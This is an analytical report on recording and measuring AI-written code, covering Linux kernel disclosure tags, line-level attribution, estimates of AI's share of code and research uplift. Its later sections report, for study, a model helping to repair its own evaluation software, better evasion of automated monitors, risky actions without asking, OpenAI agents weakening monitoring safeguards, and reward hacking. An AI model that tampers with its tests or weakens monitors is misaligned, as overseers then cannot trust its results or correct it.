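On 22 July, Corbet reposted Brauner's shorter tag to see whether the project agreed. Corbet (2026) mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing "Assisted-by" lines from patches before applying them, and asked whether the change would stop this. If the line is removed, a commit whose author followed the rule looks the same in the history as one whose author hid AI use.

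Ryabitsev, who works on the kernel's development tools, replied with an example from one of them:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

An instruction file was enough to make the agent add these categories. A reviewer can see from them that the model had a part in the design, which the label "LLM" alone does not show. For the grading script, the label "codegen, tests" would give the same warning as the sentence in the commit message, and software could search for it.

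### The rule after October 2026

The kernel's documentation adopted Brauner's "Assisted-by: LLM" without Ryabitsev's categories or Hildenbrand's threshold. Maintainers then decided in October to drop the requirement. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, quotes LWN's report that maintainers still want to know how a contributor created a patch, but want this in the cover letter, the introductory email that accompanies a set of patches. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is therefore too strong. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) treated the removal as settled, but a day later Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still called it a proposal. According to *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre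 du code généré par l'IA*, Torvalds opposed a developer who wanted to keep the disclosure rule.

The October decision concerned the tag. The rule that only humans may sign off and the submitter's responsibility for the code are separate. The Linux kernel documentation from before that decision also told AI assistants never to send bug reports themselves, and to state explicitly if they could not build or test a fix. A reviewer can act more easily on knowing that a fix was not built or tested than on a tag.

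Moving disclosure to the cover letter serves Kroah-Hartman's purpose but not most of Cook's. Reviewers will know about the AI when they read the patch, but anyone searching the history later will have to find the original email for each commit. The shorter tag had already made it impossible to search for a particular model, and both reasons Corbet recalled depended on being able to do that. The LPAR post objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether a defect came from generated code. It also argues that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated work has no copyright. This goes too far, because the kernel contains decades of human-written code whose copyright does not depend on these labels.

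A company has less reason to leave the model's name out of its labels. It can require a label before code is merged and have software fill in the name from the company's own account logs. An unreleased model can be listed under an internal code name. Advertising is hardly a concern, because the people who read the company's commit history are mostly its own staff.

### Projects that ban AI code or approve it first

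Other open-source projects try to keep AI-written code out. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, a separate operating system, classes such code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it. Corbet's 2025 article describes the policy of QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, as essentially a ban.

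A ban simplifies the record only if people obey it. Under a ban, every commit is supposed to be human work, so a contributor who used AI has to hide it or withdraw the patch. During the kernel's debate in 2025, Mark Brown argued that people would use the tools silently whatever the rules were. NetBSD's approach produces better evidence when contributors follow it, because the written approval records who accepted the risk before the code went in. But it also takes up the core developers' time, which would be hard to sustain in a project where AI helps with a large share of the changes.

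One project's labels can also help another enforce its ban on AI-written code. Gilbert warned in 2025 that projects with such bans would have trouble if they imported AI-written kernel code. A "Generated-by" or "Assisted-by" line would let them recognise that code, but a sentence in an old cover letter probably would not.

### Recording authorship line by line

A trailer applies to a whole commit, so it cannot separate the agent's lines in the grading script from the employee's. Several tools now record who wrote each line while the agent works, when the editor can still identify the model's changes.

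In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published Agent Trace, a common format for such records. A record lists the files that changed and, for each range of lines, whether the contributor was a human, an AI, a mixture or unknown. It can also include the model's name, the commit and a link to the conversation that produced the lines. The link may be the most valuable part for an investigator, because someone who found the faulty line in the grading script could go straight to the prompt about blank answers, if the company or its supplier had kept the conversation.

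Agent Trace lets each tool decide where to store the records, for example in a project file or a separate database. Git AI, an open-source tool, uses Git's "notes", which attach text to a commit without altering it. Notes keep the history tidy, and a tool can add them after the commit exists. But Git does not share notes by default when people exchange code, so a record may never leave the laptop where the agent ran. Someone can also edit a note later without changing the commit. A trailer is safer in this respect because editing it would change the commit's identifier, which Git computes from the commit's contents, including the message.

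Line-level records cover only code from tools that create such records. If an employee copies a function from a chatbot in a browser, the employee will appear to have typed it. The agent is also recorded as the author of any line it typed, even if the employee specified the rule it implements.

### What editing does to the labels

To find who wrote a line, Git's "blame" function searches back through the history for the last commit that changed it, because Git does not store an author for each line. Tools that use Agent Trace can use blame to find that commit and then look up its record. How well this works depends on what people have done to the code since.

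Suppose the agent's comparison function originally occupied lines 12 to 41, and a colleague later inserted six lines above it. Line 30 in the current file was line 24 in the agent's commit. Blame supplies that old line number, and the record still uses the commit's numbering, lines 12 to 41, so line 30 keeps its label.

Next, the colleague renames a variable on line 30. Git now assigns the entire line to the colleague because it tracks changes by line, so a search for the agent's work will miss it even though the agent devised the logic. A tool could mark the line as mixed, but only if it detected the edit and compared it with the earlier record. Conversely, an agent that re-indents a function written by a human may appear to have written all of it.

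Moving a 30-line function to another file makes every line look new, and by default Git attributes the lines to whoever moved them. Git can search for moved or copied text if the user asks, which often recovers the original commit. Agent Trace can optionally store a fingerprint of the text in each range of lines. If the function moves unchanged, its fingerprint will match in the new file, but changing a single character will break the match for all 30 lines.

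Reformatting disrupts these labels more, because many teams run a program that standardises spacing and line breaks across hundreds of files at once. Git then credits thousands of lines to the person who ran it, and the old fingerprints no longer match. A team can give Git a list of formatting commits to skip, which works well where each old line corresponds to one new line, but less well where the program has split or joined lines.

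Developers often make many small commits while they work, then squash them into one before merging. The combined commit has a new identifier, and the small ones do not enter the shared history. Later readers therefore lose any record of AI use stored under the old identifiers, unless a tool transfers it. Agent Trace, as first published, did not specify how tools should handle this kind of rewriting.

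Squashing commits can also remove their trailers. The person who squashes them may write a new message, or the hosting site may use only the title of the proposed change. If the site joins the old messages, an "Assisted-by" line can end up in the middle of the text. Git recognises trailers only in the last block of a message, so a search for trailers will miss the line, though a plain text search will find it. A trailer that survives becomes less precise, because it now covers the employee's small commits as well as the agent's.

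A company can limit these losses by squashing commits on its own server, where software can copy the trailers and recalculate the line records before discarding the small commits. It could also keep the original commits in an archive. Either way, it should check the result on a sample of changes whose authorship it knows, because code that has lost its labels looks the same as code written without AI.

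### Signed build records

Software companies also keep signed records of how they built a program from source code, which are easy to confuse with records of who or what wrote the code. In a common format called SLSA provenance, the build service signs a statement that lists the program's fingerprint, the commit it was built from and the system that built it. Anyone with the program can check that it matches the statement and that nobody has altered either one.

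Such a record could show which version of the grading script produced the scores in the system card, which would matter if employees had changed the script several times during the three months. The record would be the same whether a person or an agent had written the commit, because the build service receives only the finished source code.

Signing the commits does not fill this gap, because a valid signature shows only that a person or program had access to a particular key. An agent running under an employee's account may be able to use that employee's key. To trace a wrong score to the prompt behind it, the investigator needs the build record to find the commit, a line-level record to find the conversation, and a stored copy of the conversation.

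## Estimating how much of the code AI wrote

A company could add up its labels and line-level records to find out what share of its code AI wrote, but the total would leave out every line whose label someone had forgotten or removed. Most published percentages come from counters inside coding tools, developers' own estimates, or classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise AI-written code. They range from under 30% to over 90%, partly because they are percentages of different things.

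### Counters in coding tools

Windsurf, a code editor from the AI company Cognition, keeps count while developers work. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* gives the formula:

share = 100 × W / (W + D)

W is the number of new bytes of code that came from AI output the developer accepted, and D is the number the developer typed. The editor measures both at each commit, so AI code that the developer deletes before committing doesn't count towards W. The developer's edits to AI code count towards D.

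Cognition tells customers to expect a figure of at least 85%, and often more than 95%. Most of them used to see 30–50%. The figures rose sharply overnight on 12 June 2025, with no change in customers' code, because the editor began to count the work of its agent, Cascade, which it had previously left out of both W and D. This change in definition raised the number more than most product improvements could, although Cognition argues that it can raise the number only by improving the product.

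The formula also counts documentation as code, and counts large pastes and moved files as neither AI nor human work. Deleting old code is often valuable, but it doesn't affect the score. If someone removes AI-written code in a later session, the earlier score doesn't change.

Cognition also warns that AI is more likely to write the easy, repetitive parts of a program, which can be ten or a hundred times as long as the core logic. A developer who wrote the hardest 5% by hand may have spent most of their time on it. The company therefore recommends using the percentage of AI-written code only as a guide to trends over several weeks. Customers have generally told Cognition that their percentage gain in shipping speed is about half that figure, so a team with a score of 90% would ship software roughly 45% faster.

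### Developers' own estimates

DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. Reock's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports an average of 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026, from developers at more than 500 organisations. Despite the title, this was up from 22% the previous quarter. Among daily users of AI tools, the average rose from 24.1% to 30.8%.

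A survey can cover every tool a developer uses. But few developers count their lines of code, and their answers may reflect how much AI helped them more than how much code it wrote. DX plans to compare the answers with data from the systems that store the code.

Averaging people's answers also gives a different result from measuring the code. Suppose one developer merges 100 lines, 10% of them AI-written, and another merges 900 lines, 90% of them AI-written. The average of their answers is 50%, but AI wrote 820 of the 1,000 lines, or 82%. If the heaviest users of AI also merge the most code, a survey like DX's will understate AI's share of the code even when everyone answers accurately.

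### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier needs no cooperation from developers or toolmakers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) applied one to more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. They estimated that, in the United States, AI wrote 29% of functions (self-contained pieces of a program that each do one job) in Python, a popular programming language.

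To train the classifier, the researchers collected functions that people had written, mostly from before AI coding tools existed. One language model described what each function did, and another wrote a new function from the description. The classifier learned to tell the two versions apart.

Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that AI's share of new code in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024. The estimates for other countries were 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The study appeared in *Science* in February 2026, but its data stop at the end of 2024, two months before Anthropic released the first version of Claude Code.

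Every classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the share it flags differs from the true share. Let s be the true share of AI-written functions, t the detection rate (the proportion of AI-written functions that the classifier flags) and f the false-alarm rate (the proportion of human-written functions that it flags by mistake). Then

observed share = s·t + (1 − s)·f

and rearranging gives

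s = (observed share − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a classifier flags 30% of functions as AI-written and has a detection rate of 0.9. If the false-alarm rate is 0.05, the true share is 0.25 / 0.85, or about 29%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.10, the true share is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. Daniotti and colleagues used a correction of this kind.

The correction matters most when AI wrote little of the code. If the classifier flags 10% of functions and its false-alarm rate is also 10%, the best estimate of AI's share is zero.

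The error rates also change over time. Researchers can measure false alarms on code from before AI tools existed, but people's style may since have drifted towards the AI-written code they read. The detection rate is harder to keep up to date because new models write differently from the older ones that supplied the training examples. If a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 flagged 30% of the code, and its detection rate had fallen to 0.6 without anyone noticing, the true share would be 45%, but researchers using the old detection rate would still report 29%.

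More recent studies of public code mostly look for traces that agents leave, such as account names, lines in commit messages and configuration files. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed such traces by mid-October 2025. A project counts the same whether an agent wrote one commit or most of them, so this percentage can't be used to extend the series for Python functions.

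The number of AI commits a search finds depends heavily on which traces it looks for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories and found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to October 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account, as most studies of adoption do, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Even the larger number is a minimum, because a commit without any trace looks like human work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change) in open-source AI projects by mid-2026, which is a lower bound for the same reason.

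### What counts as the code

Even with perfect records, an organisation has to decide which total to divide by when it calculates AI's share of its code. Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines in a month. An agent wrote 6,000 of them, employees typed 2,000, and a conventional program generated the other 2,000. The team also produced 20,000 lines of throwaway scripts that it never merged, and the agent wrote 19,000 of those. The whole code base has a million lines.

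| Code included | Calculation | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| All new lines, including throwaway scripts | 25,000 / 30,000 | 83% |
| Merged lines that a person or the agent wrote | 6,000 / 8,000 | 75% |
| All merged lines | 6,000 / 10,000 | 60% |
| Every line in the code base | 6,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.6% |

All four percentages are correct. The share of merged lines is the most useful for judging what customers depend on. An AI laboratory also has to consider its throwaway scripts, because researchers may base a conclusion on the output of code that nobody merged. If the faulty grading script had stayed in an employee's personal folder, its scores could still have ended up in the system card.

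### The AI companies' figures

Anthropic has explained its percentage of AI-written code more fully than its competitors have explained theirs. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's code base in May. Before Claude Code's release in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The company's leaders had previously put Claude's share at 90% or more. According to a footnote, their estimate included scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only lines merged to production. The two figures can therefore both be true, as the first and third rows of the table above illustrate. But the 80% is better evidence, because it comes from a system that attributes lines to Claude, while the 90% was a public estimate by executives.

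Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. Its attribution system has gaps, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude were generated automatically, not written by hand. If such lines made up 5% of the total, for example, leaving them out would raise Claude's share from 80% to 80 / 95, or 84%. The footnote does not explain how the system treats lines that Claude wrote and an engineer then changed, and that treatment could move the figure in either direction.

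Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) lists earlier figures of 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Pichai as saying the code was AI-generated and "approved by engineers", so his claim covers human approval as well as authorship.

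Bodkin and colleagues cite an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI wrote 80% of the company's code. This matches Anthropic's number, but it's unclear from the interview remark whether the two companies count the same code. OpenAI has also published data on how its agents perform on research tasks, but these data don't measure how much of its code AI wrote.

| Share | What it is a share of | Period | Source |
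|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | Lines merged to production at Anthropic | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| 80% | OpenAI's code | 2026 | Brockman, in Bodkin and colleagues |
| 75% | Google's new code | April 2026 | Pichai, in Semafor |
| 29% | Python functions by US developers on GitHub | End of 2024 | Daniotti and colleagues |
| 27.4% | Developers' merged code, by their own estimate | Early 2026 | Reock |
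| 17% | Pull requests in open-source AI projects (minimum) | Mid-2026 | Bodkin and colleagues |

AI laboratories probably use AI to write a much larger share of their code than most organisations do. The size of the difference is uncertain, because no two rows give figures from the same method applied to the same kind of code.

These figures are also easy to misquote. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a widely shared post that misreported the share of Anthropic's code written by AI as a share of its engineers.

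### Eight times as much code

The percentage of code written by AI does not show whether people are writing less. If an engineer writes as much code as before and an agent adds four times that amount, AI's share is 80%.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's output in 2024. That remainder includes automatically generated lines and AI-written lines that the attribution system missed, so engineers are probably not typing more than they used to. But Claude's share is due more to growth in total code than to any decline in human-written code.

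Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code comes from jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have assigned anyone to them.

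In March 2026, the company also polled 130 employees from across its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition excludes most of the extra work that inflates a count of lines of code.

Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff in 2026, but it is still a good reason not to rely on their estimates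 alone.

### From code to research output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate from the eightfold rise in code how much more research Anthropic's staff were producing. He measured this as "researcher uplift", where an uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything twice as fast. Kwa notes that the mathematics was checked by Claude but not by a second person.

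The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing the results. The exponent β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and everything else stays the same, the uplift is

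U = M^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median answer when people are asked what value is reasonable. With M = 8, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

The uplift depends on β. It would be exactly 2 if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, and about 1.7 if they had spent a quarter. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β and thinks a fuller analysis should vary it.

The formula also assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work. In reality, faster coding might leave researchers waiting for good ideas, so that they spend less time on code, or it might let them replace other work with code, so that they spend more. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula, in which a number σ sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other, from low values, where each needs the other, to high values, where they are nearly interchangeable. Kwa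 assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In every row, the speed-up multiplied by the change in coding time is about eight. When σ is 2, researchers write code 4.8 times as fast and spend 83% of their time coding, up from 50%, and 4.8 × 83 / 50 is about 8. The larger the speed-up, the less time researchers spend coding, so the uplift barely changes.

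This stability is partly a coincidence. When σ is near 1, the uplift is least sensitive to σ at M = e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If the true rise in useful code were 4.4-fold, then by the same approximation the uplift would change by about 10% for each unit of σ, compared with 2% at eightfold.

AI probably speeds up writing simple, low-stakes code more than writing high-stakes code. When Kwa adjusts for this, the estimated uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

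All these results assume that a line of code from 2026 is equivalent to an older one of the same kind, which is the weakest assumption in the argument. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and their completed changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4 and lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa replies that the amount of code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordier code probably explains little of this rise.

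Researchers may also write code of little value because writing it now takes little effort. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Researchers may also spend more time coding than is good for their research because it has become more fun.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, gives these objections more weight, suggesting that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of the code might have very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold (8 / 3), and with β at 0.5 the uplift would be only 1.6. Rush still finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that it doesn't matter which employees the average covers. Anthropic's graph counts anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average could rise if occasional contributors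 stopped.

The calculation may understate the uplift because it assumes that AI doesn't help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Anthropic's own assessment sounds lower. In April 2026, it said that AI was speeding up its progress by well under a factor of two. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it still did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. These statements are compatible with Kwa's estimate because progress also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that if computing power stays the same, the overall speed-up is roughly the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift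 of 2.8 would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8, and a doubling would need an uplift of 3.5.

Kwa's argument makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers gained almost nothing from eight times as much code. But it can't establish that the uplift is above 2, because plausible values for β or for the usefulness of the new code give a lower figure. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they still use a few months later.

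### Shares and responsibility

The percentage of code that AI wrote does not show how much responsibility the engineers bear. Bovens thought it fairest to hold each person responsible in proportion to their own contribution, but a model cannot answer for its part. If Claude wrote 80% of a change, the engineers who requested and merged it are therefore responsible for more than the other 20%. Bodkin and colleagues take this view of AI research, proposing that whoever directed a piece of work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI performed.

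The share of lines AI wrote is also a poor guide to who caused a fault, because it counts rules that an employee specified as the agent's work. A classifier is even less suitable for judging one person's work. In the example with a 25% true share and a 10% false-alarm rate, it would flag 300 of every 1,000 functions. People would have written 75 of those, so an employer that confronted the author of each flagged function would be wrong a quarter of the time.

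The share of code written by AI is more useful for deciding how much checking an organisation needs. An Anthropic engineer who merges eight times as much code as in 2024 is responsible for eight times as much. If engineers used to spend an hour a day reading one another's changes, reading all the new code at the same pace would take eight hours. A company whose AI share and total output are both rising can therefore expect a backlog of reviews or less careful ones.

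The share of code written by AI also gives a rough idea of how much code a fault could affect. If a company learns that one model tends to mishandle blank answers, and that model wrote 40% of the code merged in the spring, it knows it has a lot of code to check, though it can't tell from the percentage which files are affected.

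## AI laboratories' records of model work on safety research and tests

AI laboratories use models to write some of the code that tests those same models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) is unusually direct about this. It reports that staff used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Evaluation infrastructure is the software that gives a model its tasks, runs its answers and calculates its scores, and it includes grading scripts.

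### A model that repairs its own tests

Opus 4.6 both took the tests and helped to keep them running, which makes the results less convincing. Anthropic describes the danger that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software that measures its abilities. Such a model could make itself look less capable or better behaved than it was.

Anthropic does not believe this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It considers models trained under its current practices unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

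The lack of evidence that the model has dangerous goals is less reassuring because the model helped repair some of the software that would have produced such evidence. For example, if there was a 1% chance before testing that the model had dangerous goals, and sound tests would detect them 80% of the time with no false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.2%. If the model's repairs had cut the detection rate to 40%, the chance would fall only to about 0.6%. In both cases, most of the reassurance comes from the starting figure of 1%, which depends on Anthropic's confidence in its training methods.

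Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with its own software, and the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs also tested the model. A bug in Anthropic's infrastructure would not affect any tests they ran independently. Anthropic also studied how the model behaved when staff used it for real work. However, it found that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors, and that it sometimes took risky actions without asking the user first. Anthropic judged that neither finding was serious enough to affect the release.

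Anthropic's argument also covers only misaligned goals, but ordinary mistakes could do similar damage. A model that wrongly treats blank answers as acceptable may leave answers blank when it takes a test and count them as passes when it repairs the grading script. The harm from an error depends on the test. Extra passes on a coding test make a model look more useful than it is, while missed passes on a test of weapons knowledge make it look safer than it is. Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and says it is monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

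A later incident at OpenAI makes the concern less hypothetical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company reported on 20 October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Although this involved monitoring safeguards rather than test scores, the problem is the same because the agents had changed part of the system for checking on AI.

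In its disclosure, Anthropic does not state how many changes Opus 4.6 made, which tests they affected, who reviewed them or which version of the model made them. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. To trace a suspicious score, an investigator would need to know which snapshot edited the test and which one took it.

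The system card is much clearer about who approved the release. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which safety standard to apply. An outside forum would therefore know whom to question about the release, but not about a particular repair to a test.

### When the tests are too easy

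Anthropic had planned to use tests to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But the model roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could have ruled this out from the tests alone, so the company relied instead on general impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

None of the 16 thought the model could do the whole job with the supporting software available then or soon afterwards, but some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful software. One test gave some support to this view, as an experimental set-up more than doubled the model's performance compared with Anthropic's standard one.

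Sixteen people can't establish what the company's researchers think in general. If 17% of them believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of those people about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

METR (2026) made a related criticism of the staff survey in a separate Anthropic risk report from the same month. It found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and judged that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

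Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had clearly crossed the threshold. This safeguard depends less on such judgements. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report for Opus 4.6 and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly.

### A safety project run by agents

In April 2026, Anthropic went beyond using a model to repair tests and had agents run a safety research project. The agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. A percentage of this kind measures how far a method gets from a starting score towards a target:

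share recovered = (score achieved − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

With an invented starting score of 60 and a target of 80, the agents would have reached 79.4 and the researchers 64.6.

The result suggests that agents can be very good at raising a score that someone has already defined. However, two people are too few to represent human researchers in general, and a high score does not guarantee a useful method. Agents sometimes raise a score without solving the underlying problem, which researchers call reward hacking. To check for reward hacking, a reviewer would need the agents' experiments, including failed ones, and the code that calculated the score.

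The percentages also leave out decisions about which problem to study, what counts as success and whether to use the resulting method on a model that the company will release. Someone will have to explain these decisions if the method later fails. A short list of them, with names and dates, would help an investigator more than the two scores. Anthropic wrote in June that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that these systems could not yet design and develop their own successors autonomously. People therefore still make many decisions that a laboratory could list.

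### How OpenAI classified its agents' work

OpenAI has published broader measurements of what its agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

To find out what researchers used agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The taxonomy has six phases:

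- Decide what to work on and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and technical specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training, evaluations and hardware.
- Analyse experiments and models.
- Communicate findings and decisions.

Epoch AI divides these phases into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. It based the taxonomy on published research and brainstorming, and describes it as a first attempt.

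OpenAI counted the tokens that agents produced in each category of work. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

Token counts are a poor measure of agents' influence. An agent might produce 200,000 tokens while drawing charts and 200 while recommending that a team drop a safety test, but the recommendation could matter far more if the team followed it. OpenAI's breakdown therefore can't establish that agents had little effect on plans, even though they wrote few of them.

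The categories also mix safety research with other work. Code for a test of dangerous behaviour and code for a faster model both belong under "Build", so these figures do not show how much of the agents' work went into safety.

### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded. It classified tasks for which it could find a true outcome and grouped them by how long it estimated a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but in the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

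OpenAI's time groups measure the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent worked without supervision. An agent may finish in twenty minutes something that would take a person all day. Fortune (2026), however, described tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group as ones that took *agents* that long.

OpenAI left tasks with an uncertain outcome out of its success rates. It also left out any point on its graph that came from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Suppose it could determine the outcome of a share k of all tasks, and the success rate among those was s. The true rate for all tasks would then lie somewhere between

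k·s and k·s + (1 − k)

For example, if k were 60% and s were 50%, the range would be from 30%, if every uncertain task failed, to 70%, if every one succeeded.

This exclusion could be a particular problem for safety research. An agent that fixes a crashed program has clearly succeeded if the program runs again. It is much harder to tell whether an agent has correctly concluded that a model isn't hiding anything, so OpenAI may have had to leave out more tasks of this kind.

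OpenAI's measures cover most, but not all, of its agent use because its tools change quickly. It counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, so an average per researcher includes some people who do little research themselves.

### The November figures

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up published in November, added sections on how researchers divide their time, what agents cost compared with human labour and what researchers think of the agents. EconoTimes and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) give the main results. The table compares these with the September results.

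| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Daily agent use by the median researcher, at list prices | More than $600 in mid-August | $2,400 in October |
| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 for each workday of human labour | 5.7 per researcher per day |
| Success without human help, tasks of two to four hours | Not given in this form | 23% in March, 46% in October |
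| Success without human help, tasks of four to eight hours | Not given in this form | 13% in March, 35% in October |

The sums are what outside customers would pay for the same use. They can rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or because the models behave differently, even if the agents get no more done.

OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, and this alone can raise a success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of the tasks are routine, the overall rate is

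0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%

If researchers learn what agents are good at and make half of the tasks routine, the rate rises to

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

although the agents have not improved at all. OpenAI's models did improve during 2026, so this is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the published figures cannot separate better agents from better choices about what to give them.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models for users. An overall success rate would therefore be a poor guide to how carefully someone should check a particular agent's work.

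OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their most advanced agents for three months. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

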